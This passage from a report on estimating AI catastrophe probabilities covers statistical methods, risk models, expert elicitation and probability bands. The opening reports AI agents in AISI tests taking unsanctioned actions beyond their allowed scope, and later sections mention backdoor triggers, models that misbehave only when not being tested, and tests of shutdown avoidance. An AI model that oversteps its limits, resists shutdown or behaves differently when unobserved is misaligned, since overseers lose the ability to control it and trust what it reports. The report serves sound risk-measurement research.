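Ten of the 122 runs were affected, a rate of 8.2%. The 95% interval covers the true rates compatible with this result, roughly 4% to 15%. If the true rate were below about 4%, the chance of seeing 10 or more affected runs would be less than 2.5%, and if it were above about 15%, the chance of seeing 10 or fewer would also be less than 2.5%.

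This average combines models with very different results. AISI reports that 17 of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so nine of the affected runs must have involved Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
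| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4% to 15% |

If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often and the others less often, the overall rate would have been higher without any change in the models. The intervals for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overlap, so the table is only moderate evidence that one is worse than the other.

All of these intervals are too narrow because they were calculated as if the runs were independent. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by one agent, and later agents reused what it had left behind. If the 122 runs were only as informative as 40 independent runs, of which 3 were affected, the interval would be about 2% to 20%.

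The rate also depends on the test conditions. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended scope. But this does not fully explain the behaviour, since agents also went outside the scope in some runs with correct instructions. A customer using the same model with its filters on would probably see a lower rate, but AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

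AISI measured a precursor, a less severe and more frequent event that shares causes with a catastrophe. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe also requires the probability that an unsanctioned action goes on to cause one. The tests hardly constrain this second probability, because seeing no harm in 122 runs gives an upper limit of about 2.5% per run, even for harms far smaller than 50 deaths. AISI adds that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, which suggests that this probability could rise as agents become better at deceiving people.

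The number of comparable runs worldwide each year is also unknown. At 8% per run, a thousand runs would produce about 80 affected ones and a million would produce about 80,000. AISI could not convert the result into a catastrophe band, but a standard could still set a limit on precursors like these, and AISI could repeat the exercise to check whether a fix had worked.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest test queries

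If the events of interest are too rare to observe, researchers can try to infer their probability from events that are less rare. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a query can be dangerous even if the model's first answer to it is safe. They call the probability that a random answer to a given query shows some unwanted behaviour the query's "elicitation probability". Most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they try to predict how high these will be. The method has four steps:

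1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of 100 to 1,000 test queries.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which increases with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, extend it to a share of one in n, and convert the score at that point back into a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

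The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume it approaches the Gumbel shape, which looks like a straight line on this plot.

Suppose, as an invented example, that among 1,000 test queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. It falls by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, if the line is straight.

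| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 0.065 | Forecast |
| 1 billion | 0.45 | Forecast |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries and sampled a few answers to each would probably see nothing wrong. But a deployment with a billion queries is forecast to include one that produces the unwanted answer nearly half the time.

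Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models from 2024. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had another model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions. They used up to 1,000 of the queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be, then measured the actual value. In most of these experiments, they used the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of the elicitation probability. This takes much less computation but misses other harmful answers.

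The main method, which fitted a curve to the ten riskiest queries, forecast the risk of the riskiest query with an average error of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries, was wrong by 2.4 powers of ten on average. The main method came within one power of ten 72% of the time. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Underestimating the risk could lead a developer to release a dangerous model, and the main method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

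They also forecast the probability that the model would produce the harmful sentence at least once if it answered each of up to 500,000 queries once. This probability can be high even if no single query is very risky. For example, if each of 500,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵, the expected number of harmful answers is five. Forecasts based on 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

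The same approach worked on questions about misaligned actions, such as whether the model would choose to avoid a shutdown. The queries were 100,000 sets of instructions that a business might give the model, and the average error for the riskiest set was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the questions were multiple-choice, and a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does as an agent.

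These experiments extrapolated by at most three powers of ten, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would take six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to such scales, since the line on the plot would only have to be slightly longer, but nobody has checked. Angell and colleagues later tested the same idea and predicted risk on unseen queries reliably, but they hardly extrapolated, since they used 30% of 7,725 queries to predict the other 70%.

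A more basic problem is that the line describes only failures that become gradually more likely as queries get riskier. If someone had trained a model to misbehave whenever it saw a secret phrase, the elicitation probability would be close to 1 for queries containing the phrase and close to 0 for all others. The ten riskiest of 1,000 ordinary queries would show no sign of this behavior. Jones and colleagues also assume that future queries will resemble the test queries, though they acknowledge that real attackers adapt.

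### Estimating the probability of a single rare output

A second approach is to estimate how rarely a model produces one specific output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two families of methods for doing this.

Importance sampling makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Suppose that an output has a true probability of one in a million. A researcher draws 1,000 inputs from a distribution in which the inputs that trigger it are 10,000 times more common than usual, and sees the output ten times. Each sighting counts for only 1/10,000, so the estimate is

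10 × (1/10,000) / 1,000 = 10⁻⁶.

Ordinary sampling would have needed about a million inputs to produce the output once. Wu and Hilton instead searched for the inputs that trigger it using the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would affect the output. One version of their method changed each word separately, and the other took a random walk through whole inputs.

Activation-based methods can estimate the probability of a rare output without anyone finding an input that triggers it. They use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally before it produces an output. Wu and Hilton recorded the activations for 65,536 ordinary inputs and split each set into two parts, the component along a direction that favours the rare output and the remainder. They combined every first part with every second part, which gave 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations,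 and counted how many would produce the output.

For example, suppose the output occurs only if both parts take unusual values, and each part does so in one input out of 10,000. If the parts are independent, the output has a probability of 10⁻⁸. The 65,536 inputs will contain about six or seven unusual values of each part, but almost certainly no input with both. Recombining parts from different inputs supplies the missing pairs. As with redundant valves, multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the two parts are independent.

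Wu and Hilton tried the methods on three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of eight types, such as English words or fragments of computer code, and each rare event was the appearance of a particular "token", meaning a word or part of a word. They chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they had measured by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times in those runs, so the values they treated as true were rough at the lower end.

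Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two, and both did better than ordinary sampling with the same budget. Wu and Hilton scored the errors with a formula that punishes underestimates more heavily. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, the penalty is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The formula gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 to one ten times too high. It breaks down when the estimate, q, is zero, so each method's estimates were adjusted with a correction based on the known probabilities. A regulator estimating an unknown probability could not make this correction.

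Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the comparison without it. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. The activation-based method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method splits the rare event into a series of more common steps. If one set of activations in ten reaches the first step, and one in ten of those reaches the next, then eight steps give a probability of 10⁻⁸. This method was less biased than the older activation-based one, but it sometimes produced severe underestimates. The better method depended on how heavily the score penalised underestimates. Standard-setters have reason to prefer the method that errs on the high side, and they should never treat an estimate of zero as evidence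 of safety.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation-based methods despite their results, because some triggering inputs may be impossible to find. They give the example of a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. No search would find an input that produces a chosen output, but anyone can estimate the output's probability by treating the scrambled result as random. A model that misbehaves only on inputs it confidently classifies as not coming from a test could pose a similar problem, since testers couldn't convincingly fake those inputs.

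### What the methods of 2026 can reach

Wu and Hilton studied rare events caused by unusual inputs. Later researchers have also studied rare answers to a fixed input, using larger models. Angell and colleagues steered a model's activations to make a harmful answer more likely, then corrected for the steering. They could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ with 500 samples, while ordinary sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many. Their method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers set by training, which companies rarely give to outsiders. It also relies on another AI model to classify answers as harmful or safe. If that model wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, it will produce about ten false alarms for every harmful answer when the true rate is 10⁻⁴.

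Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, reached much lower probabilities by retraining a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. They tested more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. On GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, 95% of repeated estimates for events below 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value, which is accurate enough to place most events in the right band or a neighbouring one. But the larger of their two models had only 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates on anything bigger takes too much computing.

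This research has begun to include frontier models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates tail probabilities for ten open-weight models and two frontier models. It tests whether they use excessive computing resources, which a program can measure exactly. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the whole field "still in its infancy".

Better methods will probably lower these limits, but every one of them estimates the probability of an event that a program or a judge can recognise in the model's output. A catastrophe also depends on what people do with that output. Suppose that researchers could show that a model gives seriously dangerous help in only one answer per billion. With 2 billion answers a day, it would still give such help 730 times a year. To keep the risk of catastrophe below one in 10,000 per year, each of those answers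 could lead to a catastrophe with a probability of at most

10⁻⁴ / 730 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁷.

The real figure could be above or below that, depending on who receives the answers, what else they would need, and who might stop them, none of which a test of the model can measure.

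## Estimates for AI from risk models and expert judgement

Risk modellers combine test results with estimates of quantities that tests can't measure, such as how many people will try to misuse a model and how many of them will succeed. The method resembles the event trees used in nuclear engineering, except that AI risk modellers often have to rely on expert judgement where nuclear analysts can look up a failure rate.

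### From a scenario to a number

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a version of the method that the research organisation SaferAI developed. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a way of attacking.
2. Split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from a success.
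3. Estimate the factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. Choose indicators of how much a model could help, such as its score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Simulate the total. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times.

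The output is a probability distribution over possible totals. A modeller could then claim, for example, 90% confidence that a model with a certain score will cause more than $1 billion of expected damage per year. Because step 5 ties the factors to scores, a company can test a new model and look up its estimated risk without consulting the experts again.

### A cyber model with assumed inputs

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a simpler form of the calculation to compare the capability thresholds of different AI companies. For each type of attack,

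expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success.

AI's contribution is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, added up over all types of attack.

Their cyber model starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten types of attack. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed and cost $4 million each:

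50,000 × 0.5 × $4 million = $100 billion.

They then suppose that anyone can use a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. This adds 10% more attempts, and 60% of the new attempts succeed:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion.

| Type of attack | Extra attempts per year | Share that succeed | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password theft by phishing | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
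| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Compromise of a software supplier | 35 | 1% | $500 million | $0.18 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | $0.007 billion |
| National-scale compromise | 0.24 | 0.1% | $10 billion | $0.002 billion |
| Five other types | | | | $36.5 billion |
| Total | | | | $67.9 billion |

Apart from the $500 billion, nearly all of these inputs are illustrative assumptions made by Anterola and colleagues. They chose the ten baseline rows to add up to $500 billion, and they advise against using the values to decide on a release.

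They also have two conflicting estimates for one input. The 60% success rate comes from AISI's tests on a simulated company network, where Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the result is compatible with true rates from about 26% to 88%. But when they multiply assumed success rates for the separate phases of such an attack, they get 8.4%, and they don't resolve the conflict. Using the lower figure would reduce the total only to about $52 billion, because almost three-quarters of the harm comes from phishing and other high-volume crime.

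The result also depends on whom the model is supposed to help. The $12 billion for ransomware covers only the 5,000 extra attempts. If the criminals behind the existing 50,000 attempts used the model too, and also succeeded 60% of the time, the added harm would be

55,000 × 0.6 × $4 million − $100 billion = $32 billion.

Leaving out AI's help to defenders, on the other hand, makes the estimate too high. If that help cancelled 75% of the added harm from high-volume crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

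Anterola and colleagues rely on only one conclusion from the dollar figures, that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion of expected harm per year. Even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the added expected harm is $13.6 billion. They propose extra safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack at a fixed computing budget, a trigger that doesn't use the dollar figures.

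### From yearly harm to catastrophes

The total of $67.9 billion is about 68 times California's severity limit of $1 billion, but that limit applies to a single incident. Ten thousand thefts of $100,000 each would also cost $1 billion, and few people would call them a catastrophe.

The same assumptions can give a rough answer to the question a probability band asks, which is how often AI would add an incident costing at least $1 billion. Only two types of attack in the model cost that much on average, and together they add

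1.2 × 0.002 + 0.24 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0026 incidents per year,

or one every 380 years. This is in the band from 10⁻³ to 10⁻² per year.

But some attacks on software suppliers would also cost more than $1 billion, since $500 million is their average. The model adds 0.35 successful attacks of this type per year. If one in ten of them passed $1 billion, the total would rise to about 0.038 per year, which is one band higher. We can't tell from the model which band is right, because it has a single harm figure for each type of attack and doesn't include how losses vary around it.

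### Why biology has no numerical floor

Anterola and colleagues also wanted to propose that every company share a minimum threshold for biological weapons, but they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support one.

Some risk models divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the probabilities of success at each stage. AI has so far helped most with the stages that depend on information. If a novice had a 50% chance of making a sound plan, a model that planned perfectly could at most double the chance of a successful attack, because the practical stages would be as hard as before. The practical stages are a weaker barrier when an attacker has several ways to complete one. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. Laboratory automation and specialised biological design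 software are also making the practical stages easier.

In cybercrime, modellers can compare their assumptions with decades of incident reports. For sophisticated biological attacks, the number of attempts per year is close to zero, nobody has observed the full chain of steps succeed, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Experts can make their guesses more consistent, but they have no outcomes to check them against. The absence of attacks sets only a weak upper limit on the rate. By the rule of three, 50 years without an attack would show only that the rate is below 6% per year.

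Tests of AI models don't fill the gap. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that was hard enough to separate the best models, that outsiders had validated, and that covered the whole chain. Tests of planning knowledge are too easy for current models. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest to covering the whole chain. In these trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the published figures had no confidence intervals, so both differences between models could be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the trial as a test.

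The paper describes the floor it would set if better estimates existed. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their ranges. The floor would apply if, for example, the chance of success doubled in at least one in ten simulation runs, provided the help came at the practical stages.

### How far experts disagree

Most of the missing inputs have to come from experts. The pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) asked cybersecurity experts about the probability of a single step, a criminal group successfully creating malware. The researchers told the experts that the group had a 25% chance of success without AI, then showed them five hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark that had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours.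 For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with an AI model that could solve puzzles up to that difficulty.

The researchers invited twenty people. Seven answered all the questions, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood them. The remaining five gave final answers of 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75% for the hardest puzzle.

The experts had talked in two separate groups, and their answers split exactly by group. The group with the high answers thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other group thought that real malware development is messier than the puzzles. One member of this group wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard the puzzle was and more about whether it resembled a real network. The five answers are therefore closer to two independent opinions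 than to five. The disagreement was about how to interpret the benchmark, so running more models on it would not settle it. Murray and colleagues recommend tests that resemble real attacks more closely.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine complete scenarios. They approached 43 experts, and nine took part. All nine gave estimates for the same scenario, ransomware against smaller companies, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For every question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two limits. This scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

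The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, and their disagreement on quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Some answers were clearly mistakes. One expert estimated a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the value without it. Another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

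Asking experts about all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five simulated experts. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk was sometimes less than a tenth of what the humans estimated. The simulated experts agreed with one another more closely than the humans did, but that is not a good reason to prefer their estimates. The results for the other eight scenarios depend on simulated answers, which one human expert reviewed for implausible values. The researchers recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions.

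The link to Cybench has also quickly become outdated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of its puzzles in early 2025. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues put the best score at about 93% and rejected the benchmark as an indicator because it could no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked larger groups about catastrophes directly. In 2025, it reported forecasts of the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The two figures are in neighbouring bands, but telling them apart from experience would take a very long time. The probability of twenty years without such an epidemic is 94% at the lower rate and 74% at the higher one.

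The institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk compared forecasts by AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting other events. The median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. Spread evenly over 78 years, these probabilities are about 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, again in neighbouring bands. Even the lower figure is nearly 5,000 times the looser end of Stuart Russell's proposed limit.

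### Four uncertain factors

When factors are multiplied, modest uncertainty about each one becomes large uncertainty about the product. An invented example is a scenario in which a model helps with an attack that kills more than 50 people. The ranges are an assessor's 90% intervals.

| Factor | Best guess | Range | Uncertain by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 1 to 100 | 10 |
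| Chance that an attacker gets real help from the model | 0.1 | 0.03 to 0.3 | 3 |
| Chance that the help turns a failure into a success | 0.003 | 0.0003 to 0.03 | 10 |
| Chance that a success kills more than 50 people | 0.1 | 0.03 to 0.3 | 3 |

The best guesses multiply to 3 × 10⁻⁴ per year, which is in the band from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. If all four factors were at the top of their ranges, the product would be 3 × 3 × 10 × 10 = 900 times higher, or 0.27 per year. If all four were at the bottom, it would be 900 times lower.

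Four independent errors are unlikely to be that large in the same direction. If each factor follows a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, the assessor can combine the errors by adding the squares of their logarithms and taking the square root:

√(1² + 0.48² + 1² + 0.48²) ≈ 1.57.

The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 37 (10^1.57) in either direction, which gives a 90% interval of 8 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.011 per year.

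| Uncertainty of the four factors | 90% interval per year | Bands it touches | Chance that the best-guess band is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All by a factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 3 | 61% |
| Two by 3, two by 10 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.011 | 5 | 40% |
| All by a factor of 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.03 | 5 | 32% |

In the middle case, the assessor's best-guess band is more likely to be wrong than right. To report a band with 95% confidence, she would have to choose a very pessimistic one.

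Better tests of the model would reduce the uncertainty very little. If the company measured the second factor, the chance of getting real help, perfectly, the uncertainty in the product of all the factors would fall only from a factor of 37 to a factor of 31. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of attempts and the effect of the help.

The errors may also be correlated, since someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about all of them. If the errors always moved together, the interval would widen to the full factor of 900 in each direction. Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by drawing all the factors in each simulation from the same expert.

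A standard that asks for a "best estimate" has to specify whether it means the median or the mean. The median here is 3 × 10⁻⁴, but a few very high possible values raise the mean to about 3.3 × 10⁻³, which is 11 times higher and in the next band. Murray and colleagues found the same pattern in their experts' answers, where the mean total risk was higher than three-quarters of the simulated totals.

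### Bayesian networks and imagined catastrophes

Multiplying factors goes wrong if they depend on one another. Suppose that half of all criminal groups are skilled and complete each of two steps 80% of the time, while the other half manage each step only 10% of the time. The average success rate is 45% per step, so someone who treats the steps as independent will calculate 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%. The correct figure is

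0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 32.5%.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of such dependencies, with a probability for each factor given the factors that influence it. It can also update an estimate when new evidence arrives. In this example, a group that has completed the first step is probably skilled, which raises its chance of completing the second from 45% to 72%.

Bayesian networks can require many estimates. A factor that depends on five yes-or-no conditions needs 2⁵ = 32 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues list this among the main limits of Bayesian networks, along with the difficulty of getting reliable estimates from experts. They compare a scenario method with one based on a Bayesian network, but modellers can combine the two. SaferAI's nine scenarios are small Bayesian networks in which each step depends only on the previous step and the AI model's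 benchmark score. This structure keeps the number of questions manageable and still lets modellers calculate the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which methods count as the "state of the art" that the EU Code requires.

Neither method deals with catastrophes that nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that probabilities lose much of their meaning when analysts can't list the possible outcomes. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that have only been imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. They propose to keep moving events from the third group into the second. One team writes detailed scenarios, and insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each one is. Decision-makers receive a summary, and the process starts again.

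Suppose the underwriters have priced two scenarios, one with a probability of 1 in 500 per year and a loss of $10 billion, the other with a probability of 1 in 2,000 per year and a loss of $50 billion. The expected loss is $20 million + $25 million = $45 million per year. The writers then add a third scenario, which the underwriters estimate at 1 in 1,000 per year and $100 billion. This adds $100 million per year and more than triples the expected loss. An analyst who counted only past events would have estimated an expected loss of zero both before and after the third scenario was added.

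Carpenter and colleagues take their model from terrorism insurance. The US government's terrorism insurance programme has required insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the time of day and the wind. This is a good precedent for estimating severity. But insurers had to assume that the bomb goes off, so they got no practice in estimating how likely that is, which is the harder part of the problem for AI.

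The proposal does guard against one bias by having the writers and underwriters work independently, so the person who invents a vivid story doesn't also decide how probable it is. According to the proposal, this should restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency. But as with a nuclear risk assessment, adding scenarios to the list doesn't show that it is complete.

### Are rough numbers better than none?

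The main argument for publishing rough estimates is that others can find the mistakes in them. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction of "significantly" more harm is very hard to prove wrong. But if a model predicts ten times more damage and the damage doesn't rise, the modellers know they have to revise the model.

The cyber model, for example, gives figures that a reader with access to incident records can check for plausibility, unlike a statement such as "AI may increase the risk of serious cyberattacks." Before AI is added, the model's assumptions imply six successful attacks on critical infrastructure per year at $3 billion each, and another 1.2 national-scale compromises at $10 billion each. If these figures are too high, the reader knows which rows to change.

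The argument against giving a number is that people repeat it and forget the assumptions. Even the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study presented its figures with too much confidence. "$67.9 billion" looks like a measurement, although the authors describe their calculation as illustrative. A simulation can make the problem worse, because a smooth curve from thousands of draws can look precise but contains no more information than the few opinions that went into it.

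The first argument is strongest for common harms. Analysts can tell within a few years whether a forecast of phishing losses was badly wrong. They can't check the probability of an engineered epidemic or of human extinction that way, so an error in the total could last for decades. For those risks, the inputs are more useful than the total, because experts can argue about whether there are ten attempts a year or a hundred and sometimes find evidence.

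## Probability bands proposed for AI, tested on examples

Several groups have proposed probability bands or limits for AI. Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment published the most explicit scheme in 2025, with a spreadsheet for applying it. An assessor gives each harmful scenario one of nine likelihood levels and one of six severity levels, and a table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

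### Likelihood, severity and risk levels

A likelihood level (LL) is a range for the probability that a scenario will happen during the assessment period. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the examples in the right-hand column to help assessors judge how large a probability is.

| Level | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| LL-8 | 1 in 10 or more | Rolling a six |
| LL-7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Seven heads in a row |
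| LL-6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | A double six three times in a row |
| LL-5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | A straight flush on the first deal in poker |
| LL-4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Four of a kind in poker |
| LL-3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | A royal flush on the first deal |
| LL-2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Twenty heads in a row |
| LL-1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | A major lottery jackpot with one ticket |
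| LL-0 | Less than 1 in 1 trillion | A perpetual motion machine |

The harm severity levels (HSL) get wider as the harm increases.

| Level | Name | Deaths | Comparable events |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSL-1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | A bad multi-car crash |
| HSL-2 | Tragic | 20 or more | A plane crash |
| HSL-3 | Severe | 700 or more | Hurricane Katrina |
| HSL-4 | Devastating | 40,000 or more | The Iraq War, Brexit |
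| HSL-5 | Extreme | 3.5 million or more | The Second World War |
| HSL-6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | A third world war |

The edges of the levels come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers and rounding the results: 21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on. Wisakanto and colleagues wanted steps that grow faster and faster because harm from AI can cascade through society. Financial damage, lost jobs, environmental damage and political disruption count as well as deaths, so Brexit shares a level with the Iraq War. California's limit for a catastrophe, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, falls in HSL-2, the second-lowest level.

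The last table gives the risk level for each pair.

| | HSL-1 | HSL-2 | HSL-3 | HSL-4 | HSL-5 | HSL-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL-8 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| LL-7 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| LL-6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| LL-5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| LL-4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| LL-3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| LL-2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| LL-1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| LL-0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

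### How an assessor reaches a level

The assessor works through a list of "aspects" of the AI system. An aspect can be a capability, a field of knowledge, a form of access such as an internet connection, or a part of society that the system could affect. For each one, she follows these steps:

1. Ask what harm would become possible if this aspect were as strong as it could plausibly get while the others stayed the same.
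2. Write a scenario that leads from the aspect to the harm in separate steps.
3. Choose the severity level of the outcome.
4. Estimate the probability of each step, given the steps before it, and multiply.
5. Look up the risk level, and record the evidence and assumptions.

Suppose the aspect is knowledge of industrial control systems, and the scenario is sabotage of a chemical plant. The assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a group tries this with the model's help during the period. In a test, attackers got past the model's safety filter 30% of the time, and she uses that figure for the next step. She gives the sabotage a 5% chance of succeeding after that, and a successful attack a 10% chance of killing at least 700 people:

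0.2 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0003.

This is in LL-5, and the severity is HSL-3, so the risk level is 4. She can also rate a milder version of the same attack. If the other 90% of successful attacks kill between 20 and 700 people, their probability is 0.0027. This probability is in LL-6, and the severity is HSL-2, so the risk level is again 4.

Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that a team do the assessment. Members make their estimates independently, then compare the reasons behind any large differences and keep the highest estimate that seems well justified. A report card then shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects and the highest for the whole system. The framework doesn't specify which levels are acceptable. Wisakanto and colleagues expect developers or regulators to decide that and to attach responses to the risk levels, such as extra monitoring or a halt to deployment.

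### Problems with the likelihood levels

No level covers probabilities between one in a trillion and one in 100 million. Stuart Russell's proposed limit on the risk of extinction, between one in a billion and one in 100 million per year, is in this gap. An assessor who puts the probability of extinction at one in a billion has to round it. Rounding up to LL-1 gives a risk level of 6, and rounding down to LL-0 gives 0.

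Rounding up fits the framework better, since Wisakanto and colleagues prefer high estimates and describe LL-0 as "provably impossible". But then a developer that cut the probability of extinction from one in 20 million to one in 100 billion would still have a risk level of 6. They could close the gap by adding four rows to the scale, or by extending LL-1 down to one in a trillion on the grounds that nobody can tell such small probabilities apart. Either change would be better than leaving each assessor to choose between 6 and 0.

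Some of the examples are also in the wrong band. Anyone can calculate the exact probability of seven of them, and only three of those are in the right band.

| Example | Listed level | Actual probability | Correct level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven heads in a row | LL-7 | 1 in 128 | LL-6 |
| A double six three times in a row | LL-6 | 1 in 46,656 | LL-4 |
| A straight flush on the first deal | LL-5 | About 1 in 72,000 | LL-4 |
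| Four of a kind | LL-4 | 1 in 4,165 | LL-5 |

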